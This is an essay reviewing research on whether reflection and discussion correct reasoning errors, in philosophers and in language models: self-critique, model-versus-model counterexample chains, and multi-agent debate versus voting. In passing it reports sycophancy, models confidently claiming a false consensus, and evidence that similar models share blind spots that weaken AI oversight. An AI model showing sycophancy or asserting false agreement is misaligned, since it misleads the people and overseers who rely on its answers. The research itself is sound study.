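In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked philosophers and other people to judge pairs of moral cases, and the order of the cases affected both groups about equally. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes their larger follow-up study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The study used two kinds of case, both famous enough that many philosophers would know what the researchers were testing.

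One kind was the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch's average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or a similar case. Participants gave Switch and Push the same rating 24% of the time when they saw Switch first and 45% of the time when they saw Push first. The order effects were no smaller among philosophers than among the other academics.

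The other kind of case varied only the wording. In one example, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, combined, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, and 79% did when they were worded in terms of how many would die. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

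Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to imagine other ways of describing the case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but their judgements were just as unstable. Expertise on these problems didn't help, and neither did having held a stable opinion about them beforehand. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect that some philosophers are expert enough to resist these effects, but they couldn't find any.

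Some participants may have been responding reasonably. For instance, they might have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200," which would make the safe option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second case, but answers to that case were closer to an even split.

One of their findings about general principles did not replicate. In 2012, the order of the cases influenced whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing as a means of saving others as worse than killing as a side effect. With one order 62% accepted it, and with the other 46% did. In the later study, 59% accepted it when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, which is no real difference. Philosophers' general principles may therefore be steadier than their judgements about cases, though in the later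 study acceptance of another principle did shift with the cases people had seen.

In the preregistered study *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested whether the way five scenarios were presented affected the judgments of moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five scenarios together, presentation influenced both groups. It seemed to influence philosophers less, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. When each scenario was analysed separately, presentation clearly affected philosophers only in the choice between a safe option and a gamble. Laypeople were also more willing to divert a shark from five swimmers towards one fisherman when the question mentioned saving the five instead of killing the fisherman. Philosophers showed no clear effect there, but laypeople wouldn't either after correcting for testing several scenarios.

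Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign in either group of actor-observer bias, the tendency to judge an action differently depending on whether you or someone else performs it. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported this bias in philosophers. A related study's finding that a clean smell altered philosophers' moral judgements also deserves some doubt. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, notes that many findings about such subtle cues have failed to replicate, while the effects of wording have held up well.

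There is fairly good evidence that training in philosophy doesn't protect people from the effects of order and wording. But in all these studies people answered questionnaires alone, and nobody objected to their answers. If Mercier and Sperber are right, we shouldn't expect solitary reflection to help much. In a seminar, someone could point out that the speaker had accepted the same choice under a different description. The studies don't show how often this happens or whether the speaker then improves.

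There is also some evidence that philosophers are better at other kinds of reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention one study in which philosophers did unusually well on questions like the bat-and-ball problem. In another, philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than schoolteachers did. Training might cause this, or people who are already good at arguments might be more likely to study philosophy.

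### Does disagreement mean that seminars fail?

If seminars worked as well on philosophy as group discussion does on the selection task, we might expect philosophers to agree by now. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked philosophers around the world for their views on up to 100 questions. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 completed it. The figures below include everyone who accepted or leaned towards a view.

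| Question | Most popular view | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Does the external world exist, and can we know about it? | Yes, 80% | It depends on minds, 7%; we can't know, 5% |
| Does God exist? | No, 67% | Yes, 19% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism, 59% | Yes, but it isn't compatible, 19%; no, 11% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% |
| Should you push a man off a bridge to save five people? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
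| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |

Philosophers agree about some things, but on ethics they divide almost evenly among three theories, and some accept more than one. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers' views on some questions had changed since their first survey in 2009. They say it isn't clear whether philosophy converges on the truth, so they don't use the results as a guide to which views are true.

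The survey probably makes philosophers look more divided than they are. Its designers wanted multiple-choice questions that at least half of philosophers would know, which favours famous disputes. A proposal that everyone abandoned after a single seminar wouldn't appear. But agreement wouldn't prove that seminars work. People with certain views may be more likely to become philosophers, or philosophers may all have learned the same mistake from their teachers.

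It can be unclear whether a question has a demonstrable answer, as with Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. Among philosophers in the survey, 39% favour taking both, 31% favour taking one, and the rest gave some other answer. Yet Stanovich and West included this problem in their research on reasoning tasks with a correct answer. An experimenter who treats one side of an unresolved dispute as correct will record every change of mind towards that side as an improvement.

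The best defence of seminars is that they can settle how good an argument is without settling the conclusion. Anna and Ben both learned that their two claims conflict, but a survey of their conclusions would show only that they now disagree more. Ballantyne (2015) recalls a real case, a long dispute that Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick discussed patiently and with open minds but never resolved. Putnam thought that discussion in such cases can sometimes do no more than find the source of the disagreement. That is useful because the two people then know which premise to argue about next, but they still don't know which of them is wrong.

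This defence may also be too generous. Philosophers disagree about arguments as well as conclusions, and they didn't rate particular objections in the PhilPapers Survey. Almost half of the respondents said that philosophy had made a little progress and 42% said a lot, but they were judging their own profession. A better test would be to record what people thought of an argument before and after discussing it, and then check whether people outside the discussion agreed with the changes. Some experts have rated critiques of philosophical arguments before and after discussion, but such evidence is scarce. Experiments with human judges of AI debates instead test whether people can choose the right side after listening to two opponents.

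There is strong evidence that discussion corrects errors on puzzles when someone can show the others why an answer is right. In philosophy people often can't do this, and the experiments on philosophers haven't tested whether discussion makes up for their unstable judgements.

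## Can a model find and repair faults in its own argument?

In the experiments on reasoning puzzles, people often corrected their mistakes after somebody else gave them an argument. In self-critique, the objections come from the model that wrote the draft or from a copy of it. The method rests on the hope that finding a fault is easier than writing a faultless draft, just as a reader can spot a bad argument without having a better one. For this to work, the model has to recognise mistakes it has just made without changing the parts it got right.

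### Three versions of the loop

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used self-critique to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Constitutional AI*. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it responds that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. They next instruct it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, using one of 16 written principles chosen at random each time, and then trained a model on the revisions.

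SELF-REFINE uses similar steps to improve a single answer, with no further training. In an example from Madaan and colleagues, a model writes a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. It then criticises the program as slow, suggests the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2, and rewrites the program to use it. On a task that involved writing a sentence with up to 30 given concepts, SELF-REFINE raised GPT-4's score from 15% to 45%. On school maths problems it raised the score only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

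*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a signal of success or failure and a memory. The model attempts a task, and an evaluator reports whether it succeeded. The evaluator can be another model, a simple program or a comparison with the known answer. After a failure, the model writes itself a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. In one text-based game, the model has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug, goes to the wrong desk and fails. It then writes that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should have looked for the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeds.

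A model can improve its answer without an accurate critique. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the first answers. Large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a revision. This is possible because the researchers, in asking for the revision, already told the model what kind of content to remove. A philosopher revising a definition has no such instruction, and a revision that answers a mistaken objection may make the definition worse.

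### What happens without an answer key?

Madaan and colleagues blame the tiny gain in maths on the feedback. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Since it got about a quarter of the problems wrong, it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. The gain rose to more than five percentage points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

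In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can correct its answers without outside feedback, which they called "intrinsic self-correction". The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, as some earlier studies had done.

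| Model and test | First answer correct | After two rounds alone | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. It could also keep trying when it was wrong, which would raise its score on a multiple-choice test even if it were guessing. Without the key, every model Huang and colleagues tested got worse. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly on common-sense questions because the wrong options also looked relevant, and being asked to review its answer biased the model towards one of them. Rival answers to a philosophical question are usually plausible too.

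The effect of a round depends on how often the model fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Suppose a share *a* of its first answers are correct, it fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones, and it spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *as*.

A model whose first answers are right 95.5% of the time can gain at most 4.5 percentage points by revising them. If it changes one in 20 of its right answers to a wrong one, it loses 4.8 points, so its accuracy falls even if it fixes every mistake. A model this accurate should therefore change its first answers very rarely. In philosophy, we don't know what share of a model's first answers are right, so we can't tell how often it should change them.

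Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent corrections came from a poor first prompt. In the task with up to 30 concepts, the feedback prompt included instructions missing from the first prompt. When they put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered its score to 75.1%. A fair test of self-critique has to start by giving the model the same information the critic will use later.

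### Do newer models correct themselves?

More recent models do better, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could correct their own answers without outside feedback. The largest gains came on a logic puzzle called SAT, which asks for a set of true and false values that makes a formula true. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 79% to 93%, and Gemini's rose from 97% to 100%. Hardly any right answers became wrong.

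The results were much less impressive on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%. Its score rose by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

Stav and colleagues also looked at individual tasks in another benchmark, using other models to rate how easily someone could check the answers. Self-correction helped more on the tasks that were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. It helped little or not at all on tasks like recommending a film, which needed little reasoning and had answers that were hard to check. Definitions of justice are also hard to check, but they do require reasoning, so these results don't settle whether self-correction would improve them.

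In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to certain words and away from others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had a chance to reconsider its clue, it replaced it in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. The other four models tested improved, although for two of them the gain was too small to rule out chance. Stav and colleagues treat Haiku as an exception, but they warn that models may replace good answers needlessly when it isn't clear what counts as a correct answer.

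Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often check themselves without a separate prompt. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight of these models on five sets of maths problems. They marked each place where the working reached a possible answer and counted the text between one such answer and the next as reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer, right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

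These figures partly reflect how good the first answers were, since a right answer needs no correction. They also leave out mistakes a model caught before it reached any answer. But Kang and colleagues found that training on examples with more reflection helped mainly by improving first answers. Accuracy rose by about four points, and only 0.3 of a point came from later corrections. Reflection in the training examples may teach a model more ways to solve a problem without making it better at criticizing its own solutions.

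A model's long reasoning can also justify the answer it started with. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares a model's immediate answer with its answer after full reasoning, and finds that the reasoning often leads back to the same mistake. This resembles Mercier and Sperber's solitary reasoner, who finds support for an opinion and stops there. A longer argument from one model shouldn't make us much more confident in its conclusion if the model would have reached it anyway.

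There is also some evidence that models can correct their own reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports on tests in which researchers deliberately introduced errors into models' working. Every model recovered from some of the errors, though all except DeepSeek's R1 did noticeably worse than with unaltered working. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models write their reasoning in separate steps, look for the faulty step and start again from the last one they judged correct. The models corrected more mistakes than they introduced, without using outside answers. This method is similar to the way Dutilh Novaes's sceptic questions a proof one step at a time.

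The mistakes a better model still makes may also be harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, suggests that weaker models make more arithmetic errors, while stronger ones more often misread the problem or set it up wrongly. If so, the stronger models' errors would be more like philosophical ones. But the evidence is thin. The strongest model, DeepSeek, made only 30 errors and corrected five, and Li relied on the models to classify their own mistakes. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but Li tested this only on wrong solutions, so a model that rejected every solution would have scored 100%.

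### Shared blind spots and outside checks

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to a prompt. Copies of a model have the same weights, even if one is told to write and another to criticise. If the writer treats justice as a craft because the training texts usually did, the critic has learned from the same texts. The critic's prompt may make it look harder for faults, but it adds no knowledge that the writer lacked.

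Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to distinguish a failure to look from a lack of knowledge. He put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In his example, a model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim appears in its own reply, it stops there. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (share of its own errors it corrects ÷ share of the user's errors it corrects).

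The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, so a model that corrects 80% of the mistakes attributed to a user would correct only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui concludes that the models often had the ability to correct themselves but didn't use it, probably because their training examples contained so few corrections. A separate critic's prompt might also help by getting a model to use this ability.

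But Tsui had inserted those mistakes. When he presented mistakes that models had made by themselves as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, or they may still not have looked properly, and we can't tell which from his test. Either way, a model's success with inserted errors is a poor guide to how well it will find its own.

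A critic from another company would have different weights but might have similar blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. These findings are a reason not to count a second model as a fully independent critic.

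A test suite is a different kind of check. It runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so the outcome doesn't depend on how convincing the program's author finds it. Shinn and colleagues compared four versions of their method on 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% on its own and 60% with tests but no written reflection. It solved 52% with reflection but no tests, and 68% with both. The last two scores each differ from 60% by only four problems, so the result isn't firm, but it fits the other evidence that a model may damage good work if it has no signal to stop.

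Outside checks can also contain a model's mistakes. In Reflexion, the model wrote its own tests, and on one set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong. Reflexion solved 77% of the problems in that set, slightly fewer than the 80% GPT-4 solved alone. On another set, only 1.4% of the passing programs were wrong, and Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It could replace the sceptic in checking the steps of the earlier argument against free will, but it wouldn't test the disputed premises. Philosophers would also have to agree that the formal version uses "free" in the sense they care about. Most philosophical disputes are about premises and meanings like these, for which the critic has no outside check.

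### The Counterexample Game

Drucker and Mahowald tested self-critique on a task that philosophers do. They chose 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". Each round consisted of one counterexample and one repair, and successive rounds formed a chain.

In the mixed chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took steps in random order. Each concept had six chains of 50 rounds, for a total of 6,000 rounds. A second set of chains used only Claude Opus 4.5, at the time Anthropic's most capable model, and ran for ten rounds each, or 1,200 in total. In half of the chains the models saw all the earlier definitions and counterexamples, and in the other half they saw only the current definition.

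Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge. It classed a counterexample as valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded the case, and as invalid if the definition handled the case correctly or the case was confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant. It rated the definitions separately for accuracy and conciseness.

In the mixed chains, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Accuracy ratings rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% to 9%. In the chains that used only Opus, 69% of the first counterexamples were valid, compared with 17% to 30% in the last five rounds.

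The accuracy rating didn't keep rising, so the fall in valid counterexamples probably wasn't a sign that better definitions were leaving the critic fewer cases to find. It may instead have come from the rules, which required the critic to object and the other model to revise every time. By Opus's count, about ten out of 11 changes by the end of the mixed chains were responses to mistaken objections. In a seminar, the speaker could have said that the definition already covered the case, and the discussion could have moved on.

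Even valid objections didn't always lead to a better definition. Drucker and Mahowald found that the models often responded by adding to a list of special cases, though they had been told not to. Sometimes they put back what they had taken out. In the Opus chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles came and went about four times per chain. Definitions of "to forgive" were more stable, and nearly every chain kept the idea that forgiving someone involves giving up resentment.

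Seeing the earlier rounds didn't help. In the Opus chains, 35% of counterexamples were valid when the models saw them and 36% when they didn't. The models apparently made little use of this record, which should allow a critic to notice that a repair has undone an earlier one.

### Poker and make-believe

One chain started with the definition "a game is an activity done for fun". The critic objected that a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself is still playing a game, so the definition is too narrow. Opus and all five human raters accepted this counterexample. It works like Socrates' case of the borrowed weapon, because people are surer that poker is a game than that games are always fun.

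A later counterexample in the game chains involved children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it on the grounds that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count such play as a game. Four of the five human raters rejected it because they thought make-believe without rules isn't a game. The fifth allowed that calling it a game was plausible.

The majority isn't obviously right, since people speak of games of make-believe and Opus gave a reason for its verdict. A repair that makes room for make-believe improves the definition if Opus is right, but makes a good definition too broad if the majority is. Ludwig Wittgenstein would have rejected the choice, because he thought games have no single feature in common and only resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Bernard Suits later defended a definition of games against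 this view.

One definition of "neighbour" required people to live close together, and the critic objected that a rural family's nearest neighbour might be two miles away. Opus and the human raters rejected the objection because two miles can count as close in the country. The human raters disagreed about a definition of accusing as saying that a person did something wrong. In the counterexample, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted the counterexample, one thought that the mother was making an accusation and the definition handled it, and one found the definition ambiguous.

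### Can we trust the judge?

Five human raters (Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students) each judged the same 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus chains, giving 300 rater-counterexample pairs. The raters did not know which round each counterexample came from.

Opus accepted the counterexample in 180 of the 300 pairs (60%), and the human rater agreed in only 84 of those (47%). Opus rejected the counterexample in the other 120 pairs, and the human agreed in 108 of them (90%). A counterexample that Opus rejected was therefore probably bad, but the human also rejected slightly more than half of the ones Opus accepted.

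| | Human accepted | Human rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

Drucker and Mahowald advise readers to treat Opus's rates of valid counterexamples as upper limits on what people would accept. That makes sense for the early rounds but perhaps not for the late ones, where Opus rejected almost everything and people might have accepted a few of the cases it rejected. If the proportions in the table held throughout the mixed chains, people would have accepted about 28% of the first counterexamples and 13% of the last. The decline would still be large, though less steep than the fall from 48% to 9%. This estimate is rough because people did not rate the late rounds or the mixed chains.

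The human raters often disagreed with one another too. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and individual humans. Opus was about as good as another philosopher at telling which counterexamples were better, but it accepted far more of them. It might be a useful judge with a stricter threshold, but we would need separate evidence to know whether models can rate philosophical objections reliably.

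The evidence about the definitions is weaker than the evidence about the counterexamples because only Opus rated the definitions' accuracy. We don't know whether philosophers would agree that the definitions stopped improving after two rounds. A judge with the same weights as the critic may also accept bad counterexamples for the same reason the critic proposed them. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that the models treat length as a sign of quality, which would help explain why the definitions kept getting longer.

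The models are also out of date, since Anthropic has released stronger ones than Opus 4.5, and two of the three models in the mixed chains were already much weaker than it. Opus's first counterexamples were valid 69% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the mixed chains, so a stronger critic might keep finding real faults for longer. It would still have no valid objection to offer if the rules required it to object to a definition it couldn't fault.

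Philosophers have improved their accounts of causation over many years, but they didn't work under the same rules as the models, and they might do no better if they had to produce 50 objections in a row and answer every one. It would also be useful to compare the models' revised definitions with the best definition a model can write in a single attempt. Drucker's opening definitions were deliberately simple, and Huang and colleagues showed how much a better first prompt can change the result. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the model could have made even the improvement in the first two rounds without any objections.

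## Do models that discuss a question correct one another?

A model that criticises its own draft may miss a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake. Multi-agent discussion, in which models read one another's answers and then revise their own, could help, but this depends on the models making different mistakes and on the exchange favouring the better argument.

When Du and colleagues tested the procedure in 2023, they found it effective on a wide range of reasoning and factual tasks. They also noticed that in long discussions the models mostly focused on the latest messages. Sometimes the models settled on a wrong answer, then confidently stated that it was correct and that they all agreed.

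Discussion also takes a lot of computation. If three models each answer once and then revise twice, they produce nine answers, and each model must process the others' reasoning before each revision. We should therefore compare any gain from discussion with the gain from combining several answers produced without it, most simply by majority vote.

### How much does a vote achieve on its own?

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, even though no model has corrected another. If the models always make their mistakes on the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single model.

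Most discussions end with a vote, so a researcher who compares a discussion with a single answer may attribute to the discussion a gain that comes from the voting. Discussion faces a harder test against a method that uses the same number of responses. Instead of three answers and six revisions, we could collect nine separate answers, and if they were independent, their majority would be right 90.1% of the time. Copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent, but discussion has to do better than this kind of alternative to be worth using.

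Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the effect of discussion separately from the effect of voting. They gave five copies of a small model seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They tried nine forms of discussion, which differed in the number of rounds and in who could read whose answers. For comparison, they took a vote on the opening answers without any discussion.

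| Average accuracy on the seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Worst form of discussion | 65.5% | 56.7% |
| Best form of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the opening answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On average, the vote scored higher than the discussions and took much less computation than any of them. The difference was greatest in arithmetic, where the Qwen models' opening vote was right 99% of the time. After two rounds in which every copy read all the answers, the vote was right only 76% of the time. Discussion did slightly better than the vote on some tests, such as medicine. When the copies played different roles on the medical test, including a doctor and a psychologist, the best discussion scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. With a larger Qwen model, the vote and the best discussions scored almost the same.

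Other researchers have compared discussion with voting using the same amount of computing for each. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reviews several such comparisons and concludes that discussion doesn't consistently beat a vote on the same number of samples. In one such comparison, by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), discussion or another way of combining answers won at some levels of computing, and a vote among independent answers won at others. The gains are real, but they depend on the task and on how much computing the researchers allow.

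These results are limited evidence about philosophy. A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters only if they tend to be right. If three independent models are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. We don't know whether models are right more than half the time on questions about free will. Voting also requires deciding which answers count as the same, and three definitions of justice will probably differ in wording and in substance. Voting beats discussion on arithmetic, but on a conceptual question it may be impossible, or may only identify the view the models express most often.

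### Why might discussion leave accuracy unchanged?

Choi and colleagues offer a theory of why discussion added so little. We can picture a model's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The model answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

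Suppose the urn holds *S* balls, a share *p* of them stands for the right answer, and the model reads *n* answers, of which *c* are right. Its new share is

(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*).

If the models whose answers it reads are also right with probability *p* on average, then *c* will on average be *np*. The expected new share is

(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

In this theory, each model's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. The belief may rise or fall in a particular discussion, but on average it stays where it started.

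For example, let three models each start with an urn of seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one. If all three answer correctly, the share of balls for the right answer in every urn rises from 70% to 76.9%. The share falls to 69.2% if two are correct, 61.5% if one is, and 53.8% if none is. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these shares average exactly 70%.

The vote can get worse even though the average stays the same. All three models have read the same answers, so their beliefs rise or fall together and they are more likely to be wrong at the same time. In this example, the vote is right 78.4% of the time before the discussion and 78.0% after one round.

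The calculation assumes that every answer adds one ball, whether right or wrong, which means the models count answers and ignore the reasons for them. This assumption fails if a model can recognise a better argument. If right answers usually come with better arguments, and so add two balls each while wrong answers add one, the expected share rises from 70% to 73.8% in one round. If wrong answers come with the more persuasive arguments and add two balls each while right answers add one, it falls to 66.0%.

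So the theorem leaves open whether discussion can help, which depends on whether participants are drawn more to right answers than to wrong ones. The students Trouche and colleagues tested on short puzzles clearly were. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the models' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. This could be because the models only counted how many of them gave each answer, or because good arguments persuaded them on some questions and bad arguments on others.

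The researchers also tried to make the discussion favour correct answers. In one version, a model that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the discussion. With the Qwen models, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, but it requires someone to know the right answer already. Two other versions used the majority's answer in place of the correct one. In one of these, for instance, a model kept its answer if most of the others shared it. Both versions reached about 76%, which was better than ordinary discussion but slightly worse than the plain vote. The majority would be a less reliable guide in philosophy, where a good new objection often starts with one person.

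### Right answers that give way

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) examined whether models change their answers for better or worse when they discuss a question. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the accuracy of the groups' votes before and after two rounds of discussion. Across three sets of questions, accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons and rose in nine, though many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

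On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after discussion. On general knowledge, a group of one Llama and two copies of Mistral, the weakest model, scored 40% before discussion and 28% after. Discussion helped more often in school maths, where six of the ten groups improved. A model can check a step in a calculation, whereas a common-sense question may have several defensible answers.

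When models changed their answers, they moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, so accuracy fell. This doesn't prove that the wrong arguments were more persuasive because, as with self-critique, a group whose answers are mostly right has more right answers that could change than wrong ones.

A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when none of the others agreed with it. Giving way when outnumbered is sometimes reasonable. If three independent models are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a model that disagrees with both of the others has only a 30% chance of being right. But a model that changes its answer for this reason is just counting votes, which the group could have done without a discussion. If the other two are copies that learned the same mistake, the second copy's answer adds no evidence.

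Wynn and colleagues also considered sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user or another model without good reason. They rewrote the prompt to tell the models to maximise their payoff, which was one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. This did not clearly reduce the number of changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases the number rose. Perhaps the instruction was too weak to overcome a tendency to agree. Or perhaps the models were already aiming for the right answer but couldn't tell which argument was better, in which case a reminder to be correct would not have helped.

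*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found the same weakness in small models used as markers. It tested how well models with up to 14 billion weights could judge whether another model had answered a question correctly. In the discussions, three models gave separate verdicts, then criticised and refined them for up to five rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. In all seven set-ups with the standard limit on length, the group scored about 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points below its best member working alone.

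In one study, three copies of Qwen3-4B, set to different levels of randomness, marked answers using a reference answer and discussed their verdicts. When the copies disagreed at the start, wrong arguments from the others led a correct copy to abandon its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases, even though it could have checked that verdict against the reference answer. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because the discussion ended as soon as all three copies agreed.

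Voting hardly helped these markers either. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Laddha and colleagues think that the top models share most of their mistakes, as in the example where three answerers are no better than one. If models share mistakes even when marking against an answer key, we should expect them to share assumptions about justice or consciousness, where they have no key.

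Most of the models in these experiments were small, and some were already old when the researchers tested them. Stronger models may be better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and some evidence from logic puzzles supports this.

### When does discussion help?

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The models have to work out each player's role from what the players say. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role. If a model labels Rachel a knight and Violet a knave, another model can point out that a knight would then have said something false. The first model can check the contradiction itself, so it doesn't have to trust the second.

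Three models first each proposed a full solution separately. They then discussed the players one at a time, and each model could revise its view of a player's role after discussing that player. The table shows the share of completely correct solutions.

| Players in the puzzle | Average member, before | Average member, after | Group vote, before | Group vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3% | 77.1% | 17.3% | 69.3% |
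| 6 | 27.1% | 55.6% | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 44.9% | 3.3% | 36.0% |

These gains are much larger than in the other studies, but the vote was easy to beat. It did worse than the average member even at the start, probably because the researchers counted votes for each player separately, which could combine parts of incompatible solutions. A stronger model also broke ties in the final vote. Neither point explains why the individual members improved so much.

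The models might have improved because discussing the players one by one made each model reason for longer and in small steps. A model might have gained almost as much by doing this alone. Wu and colleagues did not compare the discussions with a single model that took the same number of steps, or with a vote that used the same amount of computation. Weaker models could also have improved by copying the strongest one.

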